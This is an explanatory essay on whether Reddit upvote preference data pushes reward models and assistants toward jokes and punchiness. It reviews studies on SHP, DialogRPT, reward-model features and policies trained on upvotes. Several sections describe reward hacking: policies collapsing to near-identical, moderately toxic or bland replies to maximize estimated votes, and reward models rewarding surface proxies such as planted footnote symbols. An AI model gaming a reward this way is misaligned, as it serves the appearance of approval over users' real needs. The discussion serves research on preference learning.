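The difference matters because developers often combine SHP with data from other sources. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses a mixture of eight datasets, some labeled by paid raters and some by GPT-4. SHP supplies 93,301 pairs, or about 12% of the total. Once the datasets are combined, a Reddit upvote and a rater's judgment of helpfulness become the same kind of label.

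Some researchers also use votes to evaluate the finished model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes training pairs from four SHP subreddits and measures the results with SteamSHP, a preference model that Stanford trained on SHP and on Anthropic's helpfulness data. If SteamSHP had learned to favor jokes, a model that joked more would score higher, and the researchers could mistake its higher score for better alignment.

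### DialogRPT, a dataset built for engagement

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, used Reddit votes for a different purpose. The researchers, at Microsoft, wanted to make chatbots less bland. They trained a set of models called DialogRPT to rank possible replies by how engaging people would find them, using three measures of how Reddit users had responded to comments:

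- Width: the number of direct replies.
- Depth: the length of the longest chain of replies that followed.
- Updown: the comment's score.

The training data came from 2011 and 2012 and included 40.7 million pairs of comments for Updown. The two comments in a pair had to reply to the same text and appear within an hour of each other, and their scores had to differ by more than a threshold. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes could appear only as the lower-scoring comment in a pair.

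Unlike SHP, DialogRPT's data can mark the earlier comment as preferred. The joke at minute 3 and the answer at minute 50 are within the one-hour limit, so if the difference between 900 and 300 points exceeds the threshold, DialogRPT's data would include the pair and mark the joke as preferred, while SHP would drop the pair. The limit reduces the advantage of early comments, but 47 minutes is still a long head start in a busy thread.

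On test pairs from 2013, the Updown model identified the higher-scoring comment 68.3% of the time. Predictions based only on length were right 53.1% of the time, and those based on individual words 57.1%.

Words such as "funny" and "lol" were associated with low scores, but this doesn't mean readers disliked jokes. People usually write "lol" in response to someone else's joke, and the strawberry joke contains neither word. Gao and colleagues describe comments with such words as having little content.

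Gao and colleagues also asked people to compare machine-written replies and choose the one they would prefer to send or receive. A combination of the three Reddit measures matched their choices 62.9% of the time. Adding a model that estimated whether a reply sounded human raised the figure to 79.2%. The comparisons did not test whether the replies solved a problem.

A model trained for engagement can still rate a useful reply highest. Gao and colleagues gave DialogRPT the message "I love NLP!" (natural language processing) and five possible replies. An offer of a free textbook received the highest Updown rating, 0.612, and "Me too!" received the lowest, 0.171. None of the replies was a joke, so the example doesn't show how the textbook offer would have rated against one.

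## What Reddit preference pairs reward when length is held constant

A joke may outscore a careful answer because it is shorter. Comparing jokes with serious answers of the same length would be the clearest test, but few threads contain such a pair. The alternative is to adjust for length with a statistical model, as Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did in *What's In My Human Feedback?* for seven preference datasets, including Reddit pairs from SHP-2. Each pair has a winner and a loser, so their results also include jokes that lost, which a count of jokes among top comments would miss.

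### From two replies to a list of features

Movva and colleagues used a method that finds features in the data, whereas researchers usually decide in advance which ones to test, such as humor or politeness.

The researchers used an embedding model to turn each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtracted one reply's list from the other's to represent how the two replies differ. People can't interpret the resulting list directly, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features. It had 32 features for each dataset and could use only about four per pair, so it had to find differences that recur across many pairs.

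The sign of a feature's value shows which reply has the feature. In the raspberry thread, a joke feature might have a value of +2 if the strawberry joke were reply A, −2 if it were reply B, and 0 if neither reply were a joke. The autoencoder is trained without the votes, so they can't bias it toward finding humor in the winning replies.

The features start out as numbers without names. To name a feature, Movva and colleagues showed GPT-5 five pairs in which that feature was strong and asked for a short description of how the replies differed. They did this five times with different pairs. For each description, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then read 300 other pairs and judged which reply fitted it better. They kept the description for which these judgments best matched the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that match wasn't statistically significant. On the Reddit data, they kept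 25 of the 32 features.

Only then did they use the votes. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the two replies, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The regression estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, so $\beta$ measures how the feature relates to winning with length held constant.

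To make the results easier to read, Movva and colleagues converted them into win-rate changes. The win-rate change is reply A's predicted win rate when A has the feature, minus its predicted win rate when B has it, with the length difference unchanged. Because they had shuffled which reply was A, a reply with a feature that makes no difference wins half of its pairs. A change of +10 points therefore means that the reply with the feature wins 55% of pairs and loses 45%, not that it wins 60%.

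### What wins on Reddit

The table shows 12 of the 25 Reddit features. The implied win rates follow from the definition above.

| Feature of the comment | Win-rate change (points) | Implied win rate | Pairs in which it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, direct advice, without asking for clarification | +31 | 65.5% | 19% |
| Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 64.5% | 20% |
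| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 55% | 18% |
| Direct answer with substantive, relevant information | +8 | 54% | 18% |
| Definitive answer | +8 | 54% | 12% |
| Informal language or slang | +7 | 53.5% | 10% |
| No measurements, exact data or links | +7 | 53.5% | 10% |
| Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 | 51.5% | 11% |
| Concrete, actionable advice | 0 | 50% | 15% |
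| Curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice | −3 | 48.5% | 10% |
| Detailed multi-sentence reply with explanations | −10 | 45% | 30% |
| Brief, non-substantive reply | −12 | 44% | 8% |

With length held constant, jokes and serious guidance are nearly tied. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 51.5% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.06, compared with 0.41 for the jokes' 60% win rate in the earlier example.

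Even this small advantage may be due to chance. Movva and colleagues found that 12 of the 25 features significantly predicted which comment won, using a strict threshold of p < 0.002 because testing 25 features at once makes false positives more likely. Their table marks significance by color and gives no margins of error. But exactly 12 features have changes of 6 points or more, and the evidence for each is stronger than for the joke feature, even after allowing for how often each feature appears. The joke's +3 and the quip's −3 are therefore very probably not significant.

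The quip is the closest thing to snark on the list. It does slightly worse than the joke, but both estimates are so uncertain that the difference may not be real.

The evidence is better for some parts of punchiness. Informal comments gain 7 points and definitive ones gain 8, both probably significant. But brief replies with little substance lose 12 points. In the baker example, these results favor a confident, casual version of the oven tip over the doorstop joke.

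Comments without measurements, exact data or links gain 7 points. This conflicts with informativeness more directly than the joke result does, because a quantity or a source usually makes advice easier to check and follow. But comments that recommend books or other resources also do 6 points better than those that don't, so readers aren't simply avoiding references. Comments full of figures may be duller, or may answer a narrower question than most readers had.

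Entertainment value may also come from stories. Anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance gain 10 points, more than three times as much as jokes. This fits Lu's finding that encouragement and personal background correlate with higher scores on advice comments. However, general advice without personal anecdotes also gains 7 points. Readers may prefer a story to a vague answer but still prefer a clear answer to a rambling story. The labels are too broad to test this, because "anecdotes or encouragement" covers both the Klondike story and "You've got this!"

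### Why concise and long comments can both do well

Concise advice gains 31 points and long explanations gain 29. Both can gain because each feature has its own regression, based mainly on the pairs in which that feature is strong, and the losing comments can be quite different in the two sets of pairs.

Suppose the baker's thread also contained a question about as short as the oven tip, "What kind of yeast is it?", and a 300-word ramble about bread in general, about as long as the Klondike story. If the tip beat the question and the story beat the ramble, both conciseness and length would look like advantages, but neither result would show whether the tip beats the story.

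Because length is held constant, the +31 for concise advice is an advantage over what the model would predict from word count, and a concise comment could still lose most of its pairs. The Reddit table doesn't include the effect of length itself, but suppose, using an invented number, that every extra 100 words added 0.5 to a comment's log-odds of winning. At equal length, concise advice wins 65.5% of the time, a log-odds of 0.64. If it were 150 words shorter than the other comment, its log-odds would fall by 0.75 and it would win only about 47% of the time.

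The model gives every extra word the same effect, which is unlikely to be right. Another 50 words can turn a 10-word remark into an answer but may add nothing to a 510-word comment. Features that describe length, such as "long, detailed explanation", can absorb some of the resulting error. The results for jokes could also be off, because extra words probably matter most in short comments such as one-liners.

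The labels sometimes conflict. A "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" gains 29 points, but a "detailed multi-sentence reply with explanations" loses 10. The autoencoder evidently found two different patterns, and GPT-5 gave them similar names. The anecdotes may explain the gain, or the second pattern may involve padding not described in its label. Movva and colleagues call the labels only a starting point and recommend reading the pairs behind a feature before drawing conclusions.

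Nine of the ten strongest Reddit features still predicted the winner when all ten were in a single regression, which is some evidence that the features are not just copies of each other. Three machine learning researchers from outside the project found all nine easy to interpret and eight of them helpful for understanding what people prefer.

### Limits of the joke result

The joke feature describes jokes made *instead of* detailed guidance, so it doesn't measure how readers respond to a helpful comment that is also funny, like the tip about chilling onions. If readers like funny advice best of all, the +3 wouldn't necessarily reflect that.

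The feature also does not distinguish good jokes from bad ones. Suppose half of the jokes amuse readers and win 70% of their pairs, while the other half do not and win 33%. Together they would win 51.5%, the rate Movva and colleagues found, even though a good joke would have a large advantage. Telling the two kinds apart usually requires the post, but the autoencoder processed only the replies.

The features miss much of what decides the votes. To estimate how predictable the votes were, Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model on each dataset, using the small language model Llama-3.2-3B.

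| Method, on the Reddit pairs | AUROC | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0% |
| The autoencoder's features | 0.717 | 65% |
| The full embedding differences | 0.770 | 81% |
| Reward model | 0.833 | 100% |

About a third of the reward model's gain comes from something the features don't capture. This could be the quality of the jokes or how well a comment fits the question. Adding the post to the embeddings didn't help (0.762), but a simple model may be unable to combine a question and a reply in the way understanding a joke requires.

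GPT-5's names also fit the features loosely. Across all seven datasets, the average correlation between GPT-5-mini's judgments and the features' values was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. This average includes features that Movva and colleagues later dropped, so the ones they kept probably had higher correlations. If the feature called "joke" also responds to other short remarks, the +3 mixes the effect of jokes with the effect of comments that aren't funny.

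The result also depends on which pairs are included. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness could outweigh everything else and embeddings detect it poorly. (One line in the appendix describes removing *subjective* pairs instead, but this looks like a slip.) A joke is probably least welcome when someone needs a definite answer, so including those questions might push humor's win-rate change below zero.

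The sample included only pairs in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, with no more than 1,000 pairs from any subreddit. SHP-2 covers 70 subreddits. If the sample excluded SHP-2's StackExchange data, as the name "Reddit" suggests, it had at most 70,000 pairs, about 7,700 of them with the joke feature. Even that many would leave a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

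The cap is sensible for finding features that apply across Reddit, but it makes the sample different from the data a developer would train on. Two cooking subreddits supplied a quarter of the original Stanford dataset, but they would supply less than 3% of the sample if every subreddit reached the cap. The average effect of a joke could therefore be different in the full dataset, even if each community's taste were the same in both.

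SHP-2 includes only pairs in which the later comment won. This selection could also produce or hide an effect this small, because the regression adjusts for length but not for posting order. For example, if jokes came first in 70% of pairs before this selection, a 51.5% win rate for jokes would mean that late jokes overtake earlier answers about two and a half times as often as late answers overtake earlier jokes.

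All of the effects are correlations. The table headings in the 2025 preprint of *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues) used "affect preference", which the conference version changed to "predict preference" with the same Reddit numbers. "Predict" is the better word because other factors could explain the effects. For example, informal comments might win because experienced users write them rather than because readers like slang. Movva and colleagues add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the votes. A reward model could therefore learn to favor slang in either case.

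### Jokes in other preference datasets

Each dataset had its own autoencoder, so the "joke" feature on Reddit has no exact counterpart in the other datasets. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues wrote 12 descriptions of replies, including "makes a flippant joke instead of substantive advice". They used GPT-5-mini to judge which reply in each pair better fitted each description, across 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. They then calculated win-rate changes as before, adjusting for length.

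On Reddit, flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate. This second measurement doesn't depend on the autoencoder or on GPT-5's names for its features, so it makes the small positive result more credible. But both measurements used the same votes, so any distortion from timing would affect them both.

The abstract of *What's In My Human Feedback?* goes further and reports that Reddit users "prefer informality and jokes". That is fair for informality, but the claim about jokes relies mostly on the comparison across datasets, because their advantage in the main Reddit table is small and uncertain.

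Jokes also did well on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. This is surprising if entertaining comments do well on Reddit only because most voters are bystanders, since voters on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions. But people often go there to try out chatbots, so many may have no real problem to solve, and someone who types a silly question may want a silly answer.

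In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers compared an assistant's replies, flippant jokes lowered a reply's predicted win rate. Unlike Reddit voters, the workers had instructions to follow. The datasets also differ on informal language. Chatbot Arena users strongly favored it, but in PRISM it had the most negative effect of all the features compared. PRISM participants talked with 21 language models about values and controversial topics, which are riskier to joke about than everyday subjects.

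The differences also depend on what people had to choose from. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. If neither reply in any pair contains a joke, we can't tell from the votes whether people like jokes. Movva and colleagues therefore left out any comparison in which fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs showed the feature. Reddit comments come from thousands of people, some of whom are trying to be funny, while two chatbots answering a practical question are both likely to be serious.

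A preference for playfulness also appears outside crowd votes. In the preference data for Tulu 3, a family of open language models, replies with a serious tone and no humor had a win-rate change of −12 points. This is four times the size of the joke's gain on Reddit, but the two features differ because the Reddit feature describes a joke that replaces the guidance, while a playful reply can still do everything the user asked.

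Developers who mix these datasets would train on conflicting signals, since a flippant joke would tend to win in the Reddit pairs and lose in the HH-RLHF pairs. The reward model might average the two preferences or learn to reward jokes only in reply to posts that read like Reddit posts.

### Where chatbot users want humor

The topic of a question also affects how much humor counts. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) studied 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes on single exchanges in English, excluding ties. They told GPT-4o which reply the user had chosen and asked for the most likely stylistic reasons. They then merged the 4,469 different reasons it gave into 230 categories. The 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of the votes covered more than 89% of the original reasons. They call these 21 a "canonical basis", meaning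 a small set of preferences that can be combined to describe most choices.

| Reason for the choice | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% |
| Accuracy | 28.5% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% |
| Engagement | 11.2% |
| Humor | 1.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most votes had two reasons. Humor was most overrepresented in arts and humanities, which accounted for 17% of the votes, and in culture and society. It was almost absent from questions about computer science and AI, where users cared about clarity, accuracy, thoroughness and conciseness. Even in arts and humanities, clarity and accuracy were more common reasons than humor.

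This pattern makes sense, since people want humor when they ask for a limerick but not when they ask for help with broken code. It also suggests that a single win-rate change for jokes can hide large differences between topics. The same may be true on Reddit, where Movva and colleagues averaged across subreddits as different as cooking and law.

In the study by Goyal and colleagues, GPT-4o attributed humor to 34% of the top Reddit comments from 2022, about 25 times the share for Chatbot Arena. Small differences in the prompts can't explain a gap that large, but the two figures don't measure the same thing, because more than a third of the Chatbot Arena questions were about engineering, technology or computer science, while the Reddit comments were replies to other comments, where people often banter.

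The 1.4% figure is probably too low, because some votes for funny replies ended up in the "engagement" category, which includes reasons such as "Engagement with Humor". It also leaves out the jokes that lost, as does the count of jokes among top Reddit comments, so it is not a win rate.

The reasons were also GPT-4o's guesses, not the users' own explanations. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked them by showing 50 people 20 pairs each and asking why most people would prefer the winner. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8%. But they were guessing too, since none of them had cast the original votes.

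Vodrahalli and colleagues then trained two small language models on half of the roughly 250 votes that GPT-4o had attributed to humor, and kept the other half for testing. A language model scored each reply from −3 to 3, based on three signs of humor and three signs of its absence. The average score rose by 0.44 for one model and 0.33 for the other, both statistically significant increases. So about 125 pairs can make a model's replies somewhat funnier if humor is the reason for every choice. Reddit pairs are far more mixed, and in most of them neither comment is a joke.

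### What happens when labels are flipped

The features matter more if they also affect models trained on the votes. Movva and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, using refusals instead of jokes. Refusing a request was associated with a 31-point lower win rate, the largest effect in that dataset. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one chatbot had typically refused a harmful or sexual request and the other had complied, and users nearly always voted for the one that complied.

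Flipping the labels on some of these pairs, so that the refusal became the preferred reply, made a reward model trained on them more accurate on safety questions. On RewardBench 2, a standard test in which a reward model has to pick the best of several replies, a model trained on the original labels was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 flips, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects, including math and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

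The same flips changed the ranking of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings of 30 models from the corrected votes, 16 ratings changed by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which was developed for chess.

The experiment shows that a feature found this way can have a large effect on a reward model, and that a small number of labels can cause it. But the refusal feature was about ten times as strong as the joke feature on Reddit. Wrong labels were also easier to identify in the refusal case, because a chatbot should refuse to help with a crime however people vote, while a vote for a joke can be sensible.

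## Whether reward models trained on votes learn wit

The worry that Reddit votes will make assistants jokey depends on five premises:

1. Readers' votes favor wit.
2. The preference pairs that developers build from those votes keep that preference.
3. A reward model can detect wit well enough to give witty replies a higher reward.
4. What the reward model learns from people's comments also applies to an assistant's replies.
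5. Training a policy to earn that reward makes its replies wittier.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance that all five were true would be only 33%.

A similar argument about punchiness is easier to support, because a reward model can detect that a reply is short, informal and unhedged from surface features alone. An assistant could therefore become punchier without becoming wittier.

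### Wit in the votes and in the pairs

The evidence that votes favor wit is weak, because counts of jokes among top comments leave out the jokes that failed. In the Reddit pairs that Movva and colleagues analyzed, jokes had a small advantage that could be due to chance, while the advantages for informal and definitive comments were probably real. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn more about punchiness than about wit.

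These are averages over many subreddits, though. Jokes could easily win 60% of pairs in a dataset with chattier subreddits or without Stanford's timing rule, so it still matters how such a preference would affect a reward model.

### Predicting which jokes readers upvote

Detecting wit can mean recognizing that a comment is a joke or telling a good joke from a bad one. The first ability is enough to reward joking in general, but rewarding the jokes that readers enjoy also requires the second. Joke forums are a good place to test the second ability because nearly every post there is an attempt at humor.

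*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* includes a test on r/Jokes. The researchers started with about a million posts and grouped them by length, format and topic. Within each group, they labeled the top quarter by score as successes and the bottom quarter as failures, and dropped the middle half. A success and a failure from the same group have similar lengths, so a model can't do well just by picking short jokes. The researchers also merged near-identical copies of the same joke and deleted phrases like "thanks for the gold", which people add only after a post becomes popular.

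This left 383,786 jokes, averaging 147 characters. But the researchers scored their models on a sample of 5,000 jokes with at least 200 characters, and only 48,802 of the jokes (13%) were that long. The strawberry joke, at about 60 characters, wouldn't have qualified. The results therefore apply to short stories with a punchline, not to the one-line quips that might outscore an answer in a comment thread.

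| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Programs that check features of the text | 0.634 |
| The programs plus written criteria, applied by a language model | 0.689 |
| The same, after a search for more criteria | 0.721 |
| A language model trained on the jokes and their labels | 0.747 |
| The trained language model combined with the programs and criteria | 0.760 |

The best model scored 0.760, while guessing would score 0.5. Real votes would be harder to predict because they include votes on the middling jokes that the researchers dropped.

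The written criteria account for about 85% of the best model's gain over guessing. The two strongest were how shareable the joke seemed, with an AUROC of 0.613 on its own, and whether the joke misdirects the reader before a reveal, with 0.607. Misdirection is close to what humor scholars call incongruity, so a model that uses it has learned something about how jokes work. Shareability is weaker evidence that a model has learned wit, because judging whether people will share a joke is nearly the same task as predicting its score.

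Part of the accuracy came from features that have little to do with quality. The researchers listed 58 such features and subtracted the part of the trained language model's predictions that these features could explain. The model's AUROC fell from 0.747 to 0.641, losing 43% of its gain over guessing. Subtracting scrambled versions of the same features lowered it by only 0.004, so the procedure didn't cause the drop. But the adjustment may be too harsh, because it also removes anything the features share with quality. For example, if a longer story is funnier because of the extra detail, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of humor.

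The best model was much better at predicting which r/Jokes posts moderators removed, with an AUROC of 0.923. Moderators enforce written rules, which a model can probably learn more easily than a community's sense of humor. A reward model might therefore learn what a community forbids long before it learns what its members find funny.

### Comparing two jokes at a time

Reward models learn from pairs, and comparing two jokes may be easier than rating one. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, tested this for a competition in which language models wrote jokes on request, for example about a given headline.

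A language model first described how the jokes in each training pair differed. These thousands of descriptions were grouped into 17 features, such as having a clear punchline or subverting expectations. For a new pair, a language model judged which joke showed more of each feature, and a simple regression predicted the winner from the 17 judgments.

They did this for three audiences. The first was Reddit voters, with jokes that Tikhonov and Ivanov credit to Weller and Seppi. *Humor Detection* (2019) describes a collection from March and April 2019 with scores from 0 to 136,354. It counted jokes with about 200 or more upvotes as funny, which gave 2,025 funny jokes and 13,884 others. The second audience was paid raters, who judged a mixture of human and machine-written jokes. The third was visitors to Humor Arena, a website where people compare jokes that language models have written.

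| Audience | Rating each joke separately (%) | Asking a language model which is better (%) | Comparing on 17 features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit voters | 63 | 41 | 83 |
| Paid raters | 58 | 32 | 64 |
| Humor Arena visitors | 45 | 37 | 77 |

The 83% on Reddit is impressive but may overstate how well the system recognizes wit. Tikhonov and Ivanov warn that votes depend on timing and visibility as well as humor. Popular Reddit jokes also spread across the internet, so the training data of the language model that compared them may have included the winners many times. If the model judged familiar jokes to have clearer punchlines, the system could pick winners partly because they were familiar.

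A language model asked directly which joke was better did worse than chance for all three audiences. Its preferences may have been the opposite of the audiences', or the test may have counted undecided answers as wrong. Either way, the same general approach worked far better once a regression weighted each feature using people's choices. A reward model also learns from people's choices, so the chat model's poor results don't show that a reward model would judge jokes poorly too.

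Both studies compare jokes with other jokes. In ordinary threads, where jokes compete with answers and chatter, the best evidence on whether models detect jokes is indirect. DialogRPT's Updown model picked the higher-scoring of two Reddit comments 68.3% of the time, but nobody knows how much of that accuracy came from recognizing jokes.

### What a model learns if it misses the joke

A reward model that can't recognize wit may still reward whatever tends to accompany it. Suppose jokes beat serious comments 60% of the time, and the model can't tell a joke from a serious comment but can tell whether a comment is short and informal. Suppose also that 80% of jokes and 20% of serious comments are short and informal, and that this style makes no difference to readers in itself. If a fifth of the pairs contain one joke and the rest contain none, the pairs look like this:

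| Type of pair | Share of all pairs | Only one comment is short and informal | How often that comment wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke and serious comment | 20% | 68% | 58.8% |
| Two serious comments | 80% | 32% | 50.0% |
| All pairs | 100% | 39.2% | 53.1% |

Short, informal comments win 53.1% of their pairings with comments that are not both short and informal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would learn a reward gap of about 0.12 between the two groups. A model that recognized jokes would learn a gap of 0.41, but would apply it only to jokes.

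The smaller gap applies to every short, informal reply. In the baker example, the wrong verdict that the yeast was dead would get the extra reward, but a witty paragraph about sourdough wouldn't. With the penalty strength of 0.1 from the earlier example, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a short, informal reply by about 3.4, even though readers had voted for the jokes.

Most reward models would probably fall between these extremes and learn some real signs of humor and some surface features. Their relative weight depends on how reliably each predicts the higher-voted comment, so a model can rely mostly on a surface feature that is easy to detect, even if it means nothing to readers.

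To test their checks, the r/Jokes researchers added a footnote symbol to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the failures. If only one joke in a pair of one success and one failure has the symbol, it is the successful joke 87% of the time. The symbol predicts success better than anything in the text of the jokes, so a reward model trained on the altered data could learn to reward footnotes. The researchers' checks caught the planted symbols every time, but a developer who trains directly on votes without similar checks would have no warning.

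### From Reddit comments to assistant replies

Unlike a Reddit comment, an assistant's reply comes from a language model, is usually read by the person who asked, and often competes with another serious answer rather than a joke. A preference learned from Reddit may therefore not apply to assistant replies.

Tikhonov and Ivanov tested part of this by training their 17-feature model on one audience and testing it on another.

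| Trained on | Reddit voters (%) | Paid raters (%) | Humor Arena visitors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit voters | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Paid raters | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Humor Arena visitors | 61 | 61 | 77 |

The model trained on Reddit votes did barely better than guessing on the other two audiences. The Humor Arena result is more relevant to assistants, since language models wrote all of those jokes. But both the writers and the audience differed from Reddit's, so the result doesn't show which difference caused the failure.

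Transfer in the other direction worked much better. A model trained on paid raters' choices predicted Reddit votes correctly 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the paid raters' own choices. Reddit voters must therefore share some tastes with other people. The Reddit-trained model seems to have given too much weight to features that matter mainly on Reddit, such as a familiar local style. Training on a wider mixture of jokes and audiences might prevent this.

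In a second case, *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) describes an attempt to train a language model to be good-humored in conversation. Larson tried a humor scorer trained on people's ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions. The scorer learned to rank captions from contests it hadn't seen, but in conversations its rankings tended to run opposite to those of a language model that predicted whether the other speaker would laugh.

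When the scorer and the laughter predictions disagreed, either could have been wrong. Larson reviewed some of the disagreements and more often sided with the laughter predictions, but this was one person's judgment of repetitive workplace conversations. The case shows that a scorer can do well on the kind of humor it learned from and still be unproven on another.

These results concern taste in jokes, and a cruder preference might carry over more easily. A reward model that can't distinguish an assistant's good jokes from its bad ones might still have learned from Reddit to score any joke above a plain answer.

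### When votes are only part of the training data

Developers often combine Reddit pairs with comparisons that paid raters made between assistant replies, and those raters may dislike jokes. Stanford's pairs made up about 12% of the eight-dataset mixture mentioned earlier. If jokes beat serious replies in 60% of Stanford's pairs and 40% of the others, they would win about 42% of the comparisons overall.

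If jokes are equally common in the Reddit pairs and the assistant pairs, they win about 42% of their pairs overall, and a reward model that doesn't distinguish the sources would learn to penalize them. But assistant replies rarely contain jokes. If jokes are ten times as common in the Reddit pairs, they win about 52% overall, and the model would learn to favor them slightly. A small share of Reddit data can therefore determine how a reward model scores jokes if the rest of the data contains very few.

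A developer could also train the reward model on votes first and on paid comparisons afterward. The comparisons would correct a preference for jokes only if they included enough jokes to show that raters disliked them.

The most direct way to test for carry-over is to add a joke to a helpful assistant reply and see how the reward changes. A fair test needs several versions of each reply:

- the original reply
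- the reply with a good joke added
- the reply with a bad joke of the same length
- the reply with a plain sentence of the same length

Comparing the good joke with the plain sentence would separate the effect of humor from that of length, and comparing it with the bad joke would show whether the model rewards wit or only the appearance of joking. Researchers would also need to score the same replies with a reward model trained on comparisons by paid raters, because both models might have inherited a bias toward jokes from the language model they were built on. Only a difference in how much the two models favor jokes could be due to the votes.

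SteamSHP, Stanford's preference model, would be an obvious one to test, but it was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons as well as Reddit votes. Flippant jokes tended to lose in those comparisons, so even if SteamSHP gave jokes low rewards, a model trained only on votes might still give them high ones.

### Training a policy to earn upvotes

Even if a reward model favors wit, a policy may learn an easier way to earn the reward. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) trained policies directly on upvotes, using 4 million Reddit comments. Each policy generated a reply to a post or comment. In the training data, comments with positive scores earned a reward of 10 and those with negative scores earned 0.

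Their method, ILQL, learns from existing comments without having the policy write new ones during training. It starts with a language model that imitates Reddit comments and learns to estimate how much reward each possible next token would lead to. When the policy writes, it makes promising tokens more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_0(a \mid h)\, e^{k\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far, $a$ is a possible next token, and $\pi_0$ is the model that imitates Reddit comments. $Q(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the policy writes $a$ next, $V(h)$ is the expected reward before it chooses, and $k$ sets how strongly the policy favors tokens with higher expected reward. (The paper calls this $\beta$, but unlike the $\beta$ in the earlier example, a higher value makes the preference stronger.) If $Q(h,a)$ is half a point above $V(h)$, the token's relative weight rises by a factor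 of 7.4 when $k$ is 4, and by a factor of almost 9 million when $k$ is 32.

To evaluate the policies, Snell and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether a comment would have a positive score. They also estimated each policy's entropy, which measures how varied its replies are.

| Policy | Strength ($k$) | Average reward (out of 10) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates all comments | none | 4.87 | 127.65 |
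| Imitates only upvoted comments | none | 7.06 | 100.77 |
| ILQL | 1 | 6.29 | 39.11 |
| ILQL | 8 | 9.05 | 1.55 |
| ILQL | 32 | 9.83 | 0.18 |

With the strongest setting, the evaluator predicted a positive score for about 98% of the policy's replies, compared with 49% for the model that imitated all comments. But the policy had almost stopped varying its replies. Its entropy was 0.18 nats, roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.2 replies.

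The same policy's replies had an average toxicity rating of exactly −5.00 with no measurable variation, so nearly all of them must have been rated −5, which means moderately toxic. Together with the low entropy, this suggests that the policy gave much the same reply to every comment. Such replies could hardly be witty, since a witty reply usually depends on the comment it answers.

A simpler version of the method failed in a different way. As its strength rose from 1 to 8, its average reward fell from 6.23 to 0.09. It had also stopped varying its replies, but had settled on something the evaluator predicted people would downvote. Optimizing harder for estimated votes can therefore make a policy less popular if the estimate is wrong about the replies the policy ends up writing.

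Snell and colleagues didn't measure humor, so their experiment can't show whether the policies joked more. It does suggest that the policies could easily earn reward by writing short comments. When the researchers asked people to judge whether comments would get upvotes, the answers were unreliable, partly because many of the comments were short phrases such as "Yes" or "Thank you", which aren't witty or informative.

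The reward's definition may also have favored bland comments. Suppose a joke has a 70% chance of scoring 300 and a 30% chance of scoring −10, while "Thank you" has a 95% chance of scoring 2 and a 5% chance of scoring −1. Under the yes-or-no reward, the joke earns an average of 7 and "Thank you" earns 9.5. If a developer turned the same scores into preference pairs, the joke would win about 70% of them. The same votes can therefore push a policy toward jokes or away from them, depending on how the developer turns votes into a training signal.

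The policies were based on GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model with a penalty for drifting from its starting point would probably not collapse so completely, but the experiment shows that a policy can earn a nearly perfect popularity score without becoming more enjoyable to talk to.

### Training a policy to get a laugh

Larson's experiment rewarded humor more directly. Two language models chatted about office tasks such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. One sometimes joked, complained or teased, and the other, the policy, had to reply naturally, with no instruction to be funny.

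The humor part of the reward depended on the probability that GLM-4.5-Air, a language model playing the other speaker, would begin its next message with laughter. Because the reward didn't come from votes, the experiment provides no evidence about what Reddit voters like, but it does show what can go wrong when developers train a policy to be amusing.

Larson first considered a reward for replies that were surprising but still made sense. A language model predicted an ordinary reply and then one with a twist. To pass, the policy's reply had to differ from the ordinary prediction and be closer in meaning to the twist, as measured by an embedding model.

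This test accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words in random order, so it rejected most of the witty replies and didn't distinguish them from nonsense. Adding a check for fluent language screened out the scrambled replies but also some witty ones, and the combination failed further tests.

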